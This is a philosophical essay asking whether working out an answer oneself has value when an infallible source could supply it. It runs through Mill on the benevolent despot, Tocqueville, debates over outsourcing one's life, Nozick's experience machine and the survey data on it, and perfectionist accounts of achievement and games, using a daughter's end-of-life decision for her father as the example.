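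A reader could also believe every one of the same sentences without seeing why the answer is correct. Matheson describes a student, Dana, who was in this position with De Morgan's rule. Her professor had told her that the rule is valid because the two forms of statement are logically equivalent, and she believed this explanation before she could see it for herself. Matheson quotes Alison Hills, who makes the same distinction in moral understanding between appreciating the reasons why something is wrong and knowing that they are the reasons.

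### Whether grasping is reasoning

A veritist might say that Dana just needed another true belief, perhaps about how the equivalence makes the rule valid. A dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 suggests why adding that belief would not be enough. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise still declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, because however many the tortoise accepts, he must still infer the conclusion from them.

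The same holds when Ruth gets an explanation along with the answer. The explanation might be that her father dreaded dependence, that any recovery would leave him dependent, and that the second fact matters because of the first. She can believe all three statements on trust. To understand the answer, she has to see for herself that these facts support comfort care, and moving from reasons to what they support is reasoning, even if it takes her only a second.

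Matheson acknowledges dissent on this point, citing Boyd, who argues that testimony can convey at least some kinds of understanding. Some everyday cases seem to support this. If a nurse tells Ruth that the lift isn't working because the power is off, Ruth understands at once, without noticeable thinking. But Ruth already knows that lifts run on electricity, and she makes the connection so quickly that the nurse seems to have supplied it. A small child who doesn't know this could believe the same sentence without understanding why the lift isn't working.

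Suppose, as a harder case, that the source could change Ruth's brain overnight, so that she woke up understanding why comfort care was right. She would have reached that understanding without reasoning, but it would be odd to say she understood if she couldn't reason about the question. She would have to be able to answer her brother and say whether a better prognosis would change her mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, some accounts of grasping centre on manipulating representations, which would include imagining changes such as a better prognosis.

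So reasoning is part of understanding itself, in the sense that someone who understands an answer can move between it and the reasons for it, and does so when she thinks about the question. She can gain this ability through a week of deliberation, but also by following someone else's explanation. Ruth can therefore fully understand an answer she did not discover herself, provided she follows a source's explanation of it.

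Ruth may think she understands when she does not, because, as Grimm argues, understanding is no more transparent than knowledge. A fluent explanation could leave her with a feeling of clarity but little understanding. The source could use Mill's substitute for a live opponent and ask her what she would say to her brother, or what she would choose if the chance of recovery doubled. She would soon find out how much she had grasped. Some explanations will also be beyond her, just as a computer could check a proof too long for any mathematician to follow. In those cases she can be certain that an answer is correct without understanding why.

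### Whether understanding is worth having for itself

If understanding is good only because it helps people correct their beliefs and deal with new cases, it has no value when they don't need to do those things. Ruth, who has a source that will answer every later question, would then not need it. The argument for the value of reasoning therefore holds only if understanding is good for its own sake.

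*Understanding*, an entry written for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, reports that James Griffin counts understanding among the few great goods that make life worth living, alongside accomplishment, pleasure and deep personal relations. *The value of understanding* (2012) examines three reasons for ranking it above knowledge: that it is more transparent, that it better mirrors the world, and that it is a greater intellectual achievement. Grimm's argument about transparency counts against the first. The second has some appeal, because someone who knows only a list of separate facts about her father misses how they depend on one another, and those connections are as much a part of the world as the facts themselves.

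People still want to understand why an answer is correct after they have good reason to trust it, as Matheson notes, drawing on Allan Hazlett. Ruth wants to see why the answer is right, and her pleasure comes from thinking that she does. A sceptic can say that she only wants the pleasure of satisfying her curiosity, but she would not be content with a false explanation that satisfied it equally well, at least if she knew it was false. This shows that people want understanding for its own sake, but not that they are right to, and a committed veritist can consistently say that they are not. Still, most people would think poorly of a life of correct answers with no idea why any of them was correct. A veritist has to treat that reaction as an error or explain it by something other than the value of inquiry.

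### Which questions to think through

Nobody can understand everything, and trying to would be foolish. Matheson imagines Stan, who hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would still lead the National Hockey League in career points if he had never scored a goal, because of his assists. Stan could collect the box scores and add them up, but he would waste his time and probably miscount. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson describes two people who manage their intellectual lives badly. The Maverick takes nobody's word for anything, and so knows little and makes many mistakes. The Codependent asks others for the answer to nearly every question, and even for advice on whom to ask. For Matheson, the person with the virtue of epistemic autonomy falls between these two and judges well when to rely on her own thinking and when to rely on other people's.

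That leaves open which questions deserve the effort. Zagzebski observes that some truths are too trivial to be worth knowing, such as how often the word "the" occurs in a McDonald's commercial. Reasoning one's way to such a truth wouldn't make it less trivial. She thinks the best cases of knowledge are those in which a person's own good motives lead her to a truth that belongs in a good life. Mill thought people should be able to answer at least the common objections to their beliefs on the subjects where it is most important to be right. By either standard, the question of why her father should die now rather than in several years deserves Ruth's thought more than hockey statistics do.

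Ruth can ask the source right away and still think the question through. Matheson advises people to save "teachable moments" for when no lives are at stake, and he warns that refusing to believe a trustworthy speaker until you have checked their reasons can wrong them. Believing the answer first and asking for the reasons afterward avoids both harms. Ruth can ask on the first day, have her father treated accordingly, and try to understand the decision later, when she is less tired.

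## The benevolent authority and the development of the mind

Once the doctors have acted on the source's answer, nothing Ruth works out can affect her father. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill doubted that many people would go on thinking when their conclusions could have no effect, and he built his case against benevolent rule on that doubt. People had long said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good monarch. Mill called this a radical and pernicious misconception of what good government is.

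### The good despot

Mill conceded to his opponents that a well-meaning despot would make good laws and repeal bad ones, put the best people in positions of trust, and run the courts and the taxes as well as the country's circumstances allowed. But he pointed out that this was a large concession, because good intentions would not be enough. The despot would also have to know in detail how every branch of the administration was working in every district, with the same twenty-four hours a day as the humblest labourer. Failing that, he would have to pick out many honest and able officials, and also the few people fit to supervise them. Mill doubted that anyone so gifted would take the job, except to rescue a country from something intolerable and prepare it for something better.

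Then he set the difficulty aside and asked what such a country would be like. He answered that one man of superhuman energy would manage everything for "a mentally passive people".

Mill thought that this passivity followed from absolute power. A despot's subjects have no say in public affairs. At most they can make suggestions, and the ruler will probably hear only those from people with established reputations. Thinking about public questions therefore changes nothing. Mill claimed that all but a few minds in a generation need the prospect of some practical use to make a serious mental effort, so most people stop thinking about public questions, never prepare for offices they have no chance of holding, and understand government only as well as someone who has never handled a tool understands carpentry.

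Mill thought their feelings would shrink too, because people come to care about things by doing something for them. Even affection within a family, he believed, depends on voluntary kindnesses. Someone with nothing to do for his country will not care about it, and Mill quoted with approval an old saying that a despotism has at most one patriot, the despot himself. He expected even religion to dwindle into each believer's concern for his own salvation rather than widen people's sympathies. Most people would think only about their material interests and, once those were secure, about their amusements. He predicted that a nation in this condition would decline within a few generations, and that a stronger despot or a more energetic neighbour might well conquer it.

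Mill's argument depends mostly on his claim about motives, and he gave little evidence for it. People put great effort into solving chess problems, tracing family trees and picking football teams they will never manage. Mill accepted that some scholars study for pleasure, but he thought them rare. His claim also raises a problem for democracies. In an electorate of millions, one vote almost never changes the result, so a voter has hardly more practical reason to study tariffs than a despot's subject has. Later in the same chapter, Mill recommended giving ordinary people public work, such as jury service and parish office, in which their opinions do affect what happens. This is a sensible remedy, but it suggests that the benefit comes from taking part in particular decisions, and that merely living under a representative government would provide little of it.

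To test whether a despot could avoid these effects, Mill imagined one who permits a free press, lets towns run their own affairs and consults elected councils, but keeps the power to tax and the final say on legislation. Such a ruler would do away with many of the evils of despotism, but sooner or later a majority would oppose one of his measures. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. Otherwise he would have to suppress the opposition or live with a permanent quarrel, which Mill expected him to lose. A despot who educated his people would eventually face the same choice. The leaders of French philosophy in the eighteenth century had Jesuit teachers, and even that schooling made them want freedom. Mill concluded that any education that aims to make people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions.

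Mill also claimed that, in a country at all advanced, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it saps people's energies more thoroughly. His example was Augustus, the first Roman emperor, who ruled mildly for decades. Mill thought that the Romans would otherwise have had the spirit to rebel against his more odious successor, Tiberius. This is a guess, and the long series of civil wars before Augustus had given the Romans another good reason not to rebel. In this example, the harm of good government also comes from the bad government that may follow it, so people with a guarantee against a ruler like Tiberius could reasonably ignore the warning.

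### Tocqueville's guardians

Mill's despot manages only people's shared affairs and leaves households to run their own, which Mill thought would keep some intelligence alive within a narrow range. The despot would presumably have left the decision about the ventilator to Ruth. Two decades earlier, Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, which Mill had reviewed, described a power that would manage household affairs too.

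Tocqueville thought that democratic nations had less to fear from tyrants than from guardians. He pictured a crowd of equal and similar people, each absorbed in small pleasures and a circle of family and friends. Above them stands an "immense and tutelary power" that provides for their security, manages their principal concerns, directs their industry and divides up their inheritances. It would be like a parent if it prepared them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children. It lets them enjoy themselves provided they think of nothing else, and it might as well spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". In the older translation quoted here, such a power does not destroy but "prevents existence". Liberty Fund's English edition has "prevents birth", which better conveys that the power's subjects may never acquire the abilities that other people lose.

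Tocqueville worried more about government control of small matters than of great ones, because demanding obedience on a few important occasions burdens few people, while regulating minor affairs frustrates everyone's will daily until they stop exercising it. He granted that elections make subjection less degrading, but did not think they would cure this. Citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it, consoled that they had chosen him, and after some years they would no longer be able to choose well.

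Mill's subjects stop thinking about politics because their thoughts have no effect on it, whereas Tocqueville's stop thinking because they have so little left to decide. Ruth's single question about her father should therefore hardly trouble Tocqueville. He would worry much more if she also asked the source every day what to cook, whom to call and when to go to bed.

### Choosing for oneself

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gave three reasons against living by custom. First, other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly but reached a conclusion that doesn't suit the person following the custom. Third, even if a custom is good and suits that person, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of the qualities that distinguish a human being.

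Only the last of these reasons applies when the answers are guaranteed, and it rests on Mill's comparison of mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. He held that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, gather materials, decide, and then keep firmly to his decision. Mill admitted that a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without doing any of this. "But what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" he asked. This is nearly the equal-answers comparison, and Mill clearly expected his readers to find the guided life worse.

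He then imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He wrote that replacing the men and women of the civilised world with these machines would be a considerable loss, even though those people were only starved specimens of what human beings could become.

Most readers will agree with Mill, but his example is a poor test of the value of choosing. If automatons replace people altogether, nobody lives in the houses or eats the corn, and even someone who cared only about pleasure would call that a disaster. A fairer comparison keeps the people and has the automatons work for them. It is then much less clear that anything has gone wrong, at least with the houses and the corn. The prayers are different, because a machine that recites the words at the right hour has not obviously prayed, and it certainly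 has not prayed on behalf of somebody who has forgotten about God. Mill's list mixes activities whose results anyone could supply with activities that have no result apart from a person's doing them, and he does not ask which kind of activity choosing a plan of life is.

### Cause of happiness or part of it

Mill's words can support both the view that individuality is a means to happiness and the view that it is part of happiness. In the chapter's title, he called it one of the elements of well-being, and he complained that people seldom see "any intrinsic worth" in spontaneity. But he also called the free development of individuality a "necessary part and condition" of civilisation and culture, which blurs the distinction Moore later drew between parts and means.

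The order of his argument is better evidence. After equating individuality with development, he said he might stop there, because he could think of no higher praise for any state of affairs than that it brings people nearer to the best they can be. He went on only because this would not convince those who most needed convincing, and for them he added that original people discover new truths and start better practices that everyone else can learn from. He evidently thought the usefulness of individuality was an extra argument for people who did not already see its worth.

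As a utilitarian, Mill held that only happiness is desirable as an end, and in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. He could still place special value on using the mind because he ranked pleasures by quality as well as quantity. In his view, one pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all people who know both prefer it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other even though it brings more discontent. He thought that people who know both kinds decidedly prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, and he concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

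Scholars disagree about what makes these pleasures higher. Hedonist readers such as Roger Crisp take Mill at his word and hold that he valued thinking for the especially good kind of enjoyment it gives. David Brink and others place him closer to Aristotle, who identified happiness, or *eudaimonia*, with living and acting well. On this eudaimonist reading, the higher pleasures are the activities themselves, and exercising the capacity to deliberate is a large part of happiness. These readers can cite a later chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill says that people who first want virtue as a means may come to want it as part of their happiness. They can also ask how a dissatisfied Socrates could be the happier man if happiness is a feeling. Hedonists reply that Mill distinguished happiness from contentment, so Socrates may have the better pleasures and still be discontented.

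If a despot gave people a drug that produced exactly the enjoyment of working out a proof without their working anything out, a hedonist reading of Mill would imply that they had lost nothing, and a eudaimonist reading that they had lost nearly everything. The two readings differ much less over an ordinary good despot. He could fill the country with free universities, and subjects who spent their days on geometry and Greek would enjoy higher pleasures on either reading. To show that they also need to decide their own affairs, a reader of Mill has to add that geometry is no substitute for deliberating about what to do.

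Mill can use his test to answer subjects who say they are content. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that easily dies, and people who have lost that capacity cannot judge between the two kinds of life. The pupils of the Jesuits were better judges, and they wanted their freedom. But many people with well-developed minds also want to leave some of their reasoning to others, such as the work of preparing a tax return.

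### The peoples Mill excepted

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill excluded children and what he called backward societies from his principle of individual liberty. He wrote that despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and actually brought it about. This exception covered the rule of the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf and had employed Mill for most of his working life.

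Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), reconstruct Mill's programme. A people that lives by fighting and plunder first has to learn obedience and steady work, and Mill thought even slavery might be justifiable as a way to teach these. The ruler then replaces personal commands with general laws, which leave people to manage the details of their lives. Chiu and Taylor suggest that peasant proprietorship best illustrates this stage. A farmer who owns his land, or pays a fixed rent for it, keeps whatever he produces beyond the rent, and has to plan, save and judge for himself. Finally, the ruler encourages his subjects to resist tyranny and gives them the institutions they will need to govern themselves. His authority ends once free and equal discussion can improve his subjects.

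Two of the scholars whom Chiu and Taylor answer criticize this theory. Mehta accuses Mill of ranking progress above consent, and Pitts says that Mill avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse. Chiu and Taylor think that both underrate how detailed and conditional the theory was, but they also conclude that it is problematic. They think Mill's explanation of why any despot would work patiently towards his own removal is especially weak, because it relies on the cunning of history and on faith in disinterested officials.

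The exception weakens Mill's claim about the good despot. If absolute rule can prepare people for freedom, then he was wrong to say that passivity is implied "in the very idea of absolute power". The peasants he describes also develop prudence and intelligence by running their own farms, even without a vote. Control over one's private affairs may therefore produce much of the mental development that he credited to political freedom.

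Mill would let the wise rule the less wise only if the less wise could not improve through persuasion, however far ahead of them the rulers were. Chiu and Taylor point to his treatment of the Mormons. He considered their polygamy a direct infringement of liberty, but he denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised, and said that the Mormons' critics could send missionaries. So Mill would not have let even a vastly wiser authority govern Victorian Englishmen.

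But somebody has to judge whether a people can improve through discussion, and in a colony that was the colonial government. It could dismiss its subjects' objections as further proof that they were not ready. Mill condemned the same assumption of infallibility in censors, but gave no sign of noticing it here. One of his examples of an improving despot was the Mughal emperor Akbar, who invited scholars of rival religions to debate at his court, so at least some of Akbar's subjects seem to have been ready for discussion.

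The exception also suggests that Mill valued self-government mainly for the development it brings, since he was prepared to withhold it wherever he thought that would develop people more. If so, he would find it hard to object to an authority that developed capable adults just as well as freedom does. He thought no such authority could exist, but we can imagine one in a thought experiment.

### A despot without the defects

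Suppose the authority keeps everyone's mind in use by having citizens spend their mornings on hard problems, read its full reasons for every decision, and debate public questions in assemblies whose votes change nothing. If minds are like muscles, this should strengthen them, because people can get strong in a gym as well as by carrying bricks. Mill would object that few people will make the effort when nothing depends on it. But the authority could offer prizes, and chess players already work very hard at a game that has no consequences outside it. He might also insist that only real choices exercise judgment. But pilots learn to handle emergencies in simulators, so practice decisions would probably teach people something about real ones.

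Suppose the authority has no successor, never becomes corrupt, and no neighbour can conquer it. Then the objection about Tiberius and the prediction of national decline no longer apply.

Suppose finally that the citizens can dismiss the authority whenever they like. They are well practiced in governing themselves, so Tocqueville's objection to elected guardians, that people who have lost this habit cannot choose well, no longer applies. A majority could still keep the authority in place over a minority that wanted to be rid of it. Suppose, then, that each person can also dismiss it from her own private affairs, though nobody can opt out of a common tax system alone. Tocqueville wrote that he cared less about whom he had to obey than about the fact that his obedience was extorted, and in private life, at least, this authority extorts nothing. Mill's argument does not apply either, since he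 said that a monarch who defers to the nation is no longer a despot, and this authority is more like an extraordinarily good civil service.

Some people will still think something is missing. Imagine a second country with equally good laws, where the citizens are just as clever and contented but make the decisions themselves. Since people's minds are equally developed in both countries, the difference must lie in what their thinking does. In the second country it settles how they live, while people in the first are like substitutes who train as hard as the rest of the team but never play. A perfectionist, who regards the exercise of central human capacities as good in itself, may say that practising for decisions is a lesser exercise than making them. But the more direct complaint is that people in the first country don't run their own lives.

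The philosopher David Enoch would take this complaint seriously, since he holds that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better because it is autonomous. He distinguishes two values in autonomy: nonalienation, which is roughly living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say. The repaired authority does not obviously take away either. It can run each person's life according to her own commitments, and she can dismiss it. Someone with a chauffeur does none of the driving but still decides where the car goes.

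### Outsourcing a life

In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), Mikhail Valdman argues that a person can hand the management of her life to experts who are better placed to run it without losing anything of non-instrumental value. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* cites the paper as one of several criticisms of autonomy and related values. Varelius reaches a similar conclusion about patients in *The value of autonomy in medical ethics* (2006), where he examines and rejects the arguments that their autonomy has some value beyond its contribution to their well-being.

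This position has a good deal of common sense behind it. People hand over their savings, plumbing and legal disputes to experts, and few feel that they have lost a part of themselves. Someone who objects to handing over careers and marriages has to explain how those differ. If the difference is that they matter more, then getting them right matters more too, which is a reason to give them to whoever will get them right. Hired experts also differ from Mill's despot because they pursue the client's own aims and the client can take the work back.

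The best reply comes from *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett's article about marriage. It discusses a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and forms hardly any interests of her own. Nobody forces her, and she is proud to live this way. Garnett thinks her choice of this life may be perfectly autonomous while the life itself is not, just as a patriot who freely joins the army then has to follow orders. He also describes a young man who dreams of becoming an architect but takes over the family farm because he believes he should defer to his parents' wishes. Garnett compares him to a novelist who builds her book on somebody else's plot. She chose to do so, but she is less fully the author than if she had devised the plot herself. In his view, a less self-authored life is worse in that respect, though it may be better on balance. If he is right, being free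 to dismiss the experts is not enough to prevent a loss.

However, Garnett's argument covers only one kind of deference, in which a person treats what somebody else *wants* as a weighty reason in itself, whatever it is. Following a doctor's advice is different because the patient defers to her judgment, not her wishes. Garnett imagines a patient whose doctor recommends one medicine and then leaves the room with an email open on her screen. The patient reads that she has a grudge against him, wants the medicine to harm him, and thinks another one is best. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take the other one. Valdman's experts and Ruth's source also offer judgments. Garnett says that deferring to judgments can undermine autonomy too, but he leaves it to others to say when.

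His example of the novelist suggests an answer. If she took her plot from a brilliant editor because it was the best available, she would be relying on the editor's judgment, and she would still be less of an author. Whether she should mind depends on what she was trying to do. The editor has helped her if she wanted a good novel to exist, but not if she wanted to write one herself. Similarly, most people just want their plumbing to work, but many of them want to raise their own children, and an expert who raised the children better would not give these parents what they want. A defender of outsourcing can accept this and reply that it only shows what some people happen to want, and that those who don't care about running their own lives would lose nothing.

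A stronger reply is that experts are supposed to serve the client's aims, and she may not have any yet. Someone who already knows she wants a safe pension can leave the details to a fund manager. But a woman of twenty who is choosing a career often does not yet know what she wants from one, and she finds out partly by choosing, regretting it and choosing again. Mill said that a person has a character when his desires express his own nature as his own culture has developed it, and otherwise has no more character than a steam engine. If experts choose for her before she has settled her aims, they must either give her some or predict the ones she would have reached. Even if they predict perfectly, she will not be the person the career suits, because she has not done the thinking that would have made her that person.

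The experts' defenders can answer, correctly, that parents, teachers and luck give everybody most of their aims anyway. This limits the reply, which is weak in the case of a man of sixty who knows what he likes and hires someone to arrange it. Ruth is somewhere between him and the woman of twenty. Her father had settled views about dependence, and the source can act on those. But she may not yet know how far she herself would go to keep a parent alive, and she will need a view if her mother falls ill and asks what Ruth thinks.

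## Reasoning as an activity good in itself

People solve crosswords, replay famous chess games and argue about whether fish feel pain without needing the answers for anything. They seem to find thinking worth doing in itself, as others do singing. If they are right, someone who gets an answer from a source instead of working it out misses something good, even if she understands the answer perfectly and has no more reasoning skill to gain.

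### Having the truth and looking for it

Aristotle argued in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the happiest human life is a life of contemplation. He took happiness to be activity in accordance with virtue, and complete happiness to be the activity of the best part of a person, which he thought was the understanding. Contemplation also has features that people expect of a happy life. People can sustain it longer than any other activity, it gives pure and lasting pleasure, and a wise person can do it alone, whereas a just person needs somebody to treat justly. Aristotle added that contemplation is the only activity people love for its own sake, because it produces nothing beyond itself. Soldiers, by contrast, fight to have peace, and statesmen engage in politics to gain power or reputation or to make their fellow citizens happy.

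That last argument is weak. Drumming one's fingers also produces nothing, and cooking for friends may be worth doing for its own sake even though it produces dinner. Aristotle's case depends on his claim that contemplation uses the best part of a person on the best things there are to know. In the next chapter, he concluded that happiness extends exactly as far as contemplation does, and that other animals have neither.

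Aristotle used "contemplation" to mean thinking about what one already knows, not looking for answers. He expected people who have knowledge to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still seeking it. A mathematician who goes over a proof she has known for years is closer to his ideal than one who is stuck on a problem. He would therefore have had little reason to fear an infallible source that explained its answers, since it would spare people the search and bring them to contemplation sooner. He would not have counted Ruth's week at the hospital as contemplation either, because she is deciding what to do, and he thought that practical activity aims at something beyond itself.

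The German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing argued in *A Rejoinder* (1778), collected in his *Philosophical and Theological Writings*, that a person's worth lies in his honest effort to reach the truth, not in any truth he possesses or thinks he possesses. Lessing was replying to a clergyman in a dispute over the Bible. He wrote that searching for truth enlarges a person's powers, while possessing it makes him calm, lazy and proud. He then imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the drive to search for it, with the condition that Lessing would always err. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left hand, because pure truth was for God alone.

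This choice, often quoted in praise of inquiry, is a poor guide to the equal-answers comparison because the searcher in Lessing's story never gets the answers. His reasons also have less to do with searching for its own sake than they first appear to. He valued the search because it makes people grow, a reason Mill later gave for valuing individuality, and he thought that people who possess the truth stop growing. Lessing's objection would not apply to someone who had the truth and kept growing. It is also easier to choose the left hand in a theological dispute than in a hospital, where Ruth's father would get the wrong treatment if she chose it.

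### Three machines

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), comes closer to separating an activity from what it achieves. Nozick asked readers whether they would spend their lives floating in a tank while a machine stimulated their brains to give them any experiences they chose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, they would believe it was all really happening.

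Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave or kind. Finally, many people want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct.

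He then imagined further machines to make up for what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn people into the sort of person they wanted to be, but Nozick was sure that nobody would use it and then climb into the tank. Because people might also want to make a difference in the world, he added a result machine, which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. He was most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us", and he suggested that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

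Ruth's source resembles the result machine, especially in the version where the source acts on its own answers. In the experience machine, she would enjoy the illusion of having looked after her father while he lay in the hospital without her. With the result machine, he would actually receive the comfort care she would have chosen. The source differs from the result machine only in that it always gets the answer right, while the machine copies its user's choices, mistakes included. This difference disappears in the equal-answers comparison, because Ruth would have chosen comfort care anyway.

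The experience machine therefore can't show what is wrong with the source. People may refuse the machine because they don't want to live in an illusion or abandon their families, and using the source requires neither. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick again relied mostly on the problem of deception. He described a man whose children secretly detest him and whose friends snicker at the work they pretend to admire, and said that few people would call this a wonderful life. But he also wrote that people want to explore reality, respond to it and change it, and to make real choices, not just appear to make them. If Ruth only asks the source for a treatment, she is in full contact with reality but hardly explores or chooses.

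### Who would plug in

Nozick assumed that his readers would refuse the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that most people do. Dan Weijers (2014) gave people Nozick's original scenario, and 84% were against plugging in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version and found that 71% were against plugging in.

Many of these people had reasons that the scenario rules out. Of those who refused in Weijers's study, 34% rejected something the scenario stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% said something like it would be depressing to come out every two years, as Nozick's first version requires. Philosophers are apparently no better at imagining the scenario as described. Guido Löhr (2018) found failures of imagination in 39% of the laypeople who preferred reality and 46% of the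 philosophers who did.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the thought experiment by telling undergraduates that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of those who were told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them. Only 13% of those told that they were really in a maximum security prison wanted to return, as did about half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each group had only 24 students, so the first two percentages represent 13 and 3 students, respectively.

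The prison result shows only that people don't value reality above everything else, and Nozick never claimed that they do. But if people refuse the machine mainly because they value reality, well over half of the other students should have wanted to leave. De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the status quo, meaning the life they are used to. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that risk aversion may influence them.

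In a 2014 study, Weijers examined how much of the refusal attachment to the status quo might explain. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story reduced refusals by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger reduced them by another 12, and changing the stranger's situation so that neither life was his status quo reduced them by 12 more. After all three changes, about 44% still preferred reality. Attachment to the status quo therefore accounts for some of the refusals, but the other two changes had a larger combined effect.

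Weijers later asked 140 Americans what would be best for them, using a version in which they would feel they were making their own decisions in the machine but wouldn't really be making any. Of these, 58% said they should stay out. He asked another 101 people to suppose also that all their family and friends had accepted places in their own machines, and only 32% said they should stay out. Much of what people value about the real world seems to be the company of their family and friends.

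These results cast doubt on the claim that nearly everybody cares about really doing things. Even if everyone had refused to enter the machine, that would not have proved that doing things is valuable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nozick's defenders can claim at most that the value of doing things best explains the preference for staying out, and hedonists have other explanations. The surveys also provide little evidence about reasoning in particular. Someone who stays out of the machine keeps her friends, her true beliefs and her real choices, so her refusal doesn't show which of them she wanted. None of these experiments included the result machine, which would take over only the work and leave her the friends and the true beliefs.

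### Difficulty overcome

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) builds on the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that the best life develops human nature to a high degree. Hurka counts three sets of capacities as central to that nature: bodily capacities, the theoretical reason we use to form beliefs, and the practical reason we use to form intentions and carry them out. When Ruth works out what her father would have wanted and then what to do about it, she uses both kinds of reason. On Hurka's theory, using them is good in itself, so the case in which she deliberates is better in at least that respect.

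Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) applies a similar theory to particular accomplishments. She argues that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult and must competently cause the product, which means roughly that the person understands how her efforts bring about the result. Winning the lottery is not an achievement, unlike writing a good novel, because buying a ticket is easy and the winner had no idea how to choose the winning number. Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort. She thinks effort is valuable because it exercises the will, which she counts, along with reason, among the characteristic human capacities, so an achievement can be valuable even if its product is worthless.

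Ruth's week of deliberation meets this definition because it is hard, it ends in a decision, and she knows how she reached it. Asking the source is easy, and the competence belongs mostly to the source. Bradford's account therefore explains how two cases with the same answer could differ in value.

It also has odd implications for Ruth. If her father had been more secretive, or his friends harder to trace, her decision would have taken more effort and might have been a greater achievement. Nobody who cared about her would wish for that. A more perceptive daughter who saw at once what he would have wanted might have achieved less than Ruth, or nothing. Bradford can reply that effort may be good in one way and bad in several others, and that the perceptive daughter still reasons well. Both replies are reasonable, but they make difficulty a small part of what matters in such a decision.

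A larger objection is that a hard chess problem could demand as much effort and skill as Ruth's decision. If her reasoning is valuable only because she competently overcomes a difficulty, she could ask the source on the first day, spend the week on chess problems and lose nothing.

### Inquiry as a game

Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. She accepts a rule against this only because there would be no golf without a rule like it.

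The Grasshopper then imagines a Utopia where machines supply every material good on demand, nobody has psychological troubles, and computers hold all the knowledge that can be found. One inhabitant still wants to build houses, although he could have one by wishing for it. Another wants to make scientific discoveries, although he could look them up. Both can do so if they choose not to use the easier method. The scientist is then like someone who chooses to solve a crossword without looking at the printed solution. The Grasshopper concludes that everything worth doing in Utopia would be a game, and that playing games is therefore the ideal of human existence.

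This is a problem for anyone who defends Ruth's deliberation as an activity good in itself. She knows she could get the right answer by asking one question. If she works it out herself just for the sake of doing so, she is using her father to play a game, because she has chosen a less efficient means in order to make the activity possible.

Aristotle similarly said that anyone who made enemies of his friends to bring about a battle would seem absolutely murderous. Battles can call for great skill and courage, but that is no reason to start one. Ruth's refusal to ask would be less extreme, since she means her father well. But she would still put him at risk for the sake of an exercise, because she cannot know in advance that she will reach the right answer.

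Hurka defends the value of games in "Games and the Good" (2006). On his reading of Suits's definition, a game is good partly because its goal and rules together make success difficult. The players' attitude adds further value, because they choose the game for the difficulty that makes it good. Hurka thinks Aristotle missed this kind of value. Aristotle believed that an activity aimed at a further end must get its value from that end. But a ball in a hole is worth nothing, so if golf is worth playing, its value must lie in the playing. Hurka associates this more modern view with Marx and Nietzsche.

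If Hurka is right, inquiry can be like a crossword and still have worth. Suits's scientist spends his days well, and so does a retired engineer who proves old theorems without looking at the existing proofs. People with an infallible source of answers could have as much of this kind of value as they liked.

C. Thi Nguyen finds a similar structure in the appreciation of art. In "Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement" (2020), he notes that people who look at a painting try to judge it correctly. If they did this for the sake of having a correct judgment, they should just ask an expert, but most people think that would miss the point. Nguyen compares these viewers to players who try to win although they care more about playing. Viewers value the process of exploring and interpreting the painting, and they need to aim at a correct judgment to take part in it. Adopting a critic's verdict would let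 them skip that process, like looking up the solution to a puzzle they wanted to solve.

Nguyen's account answers the worry that nobody can reason well for its own sake, without caring whether the conclusion is true. His gallery visitor does care while she is looking, but she can later find out that she was wrong about the painting and still feel that she spent the afternoon well. Ruth couldn't feel that way about her week if she learned that she had reasoned beautifully but chosen the wrong treatment.

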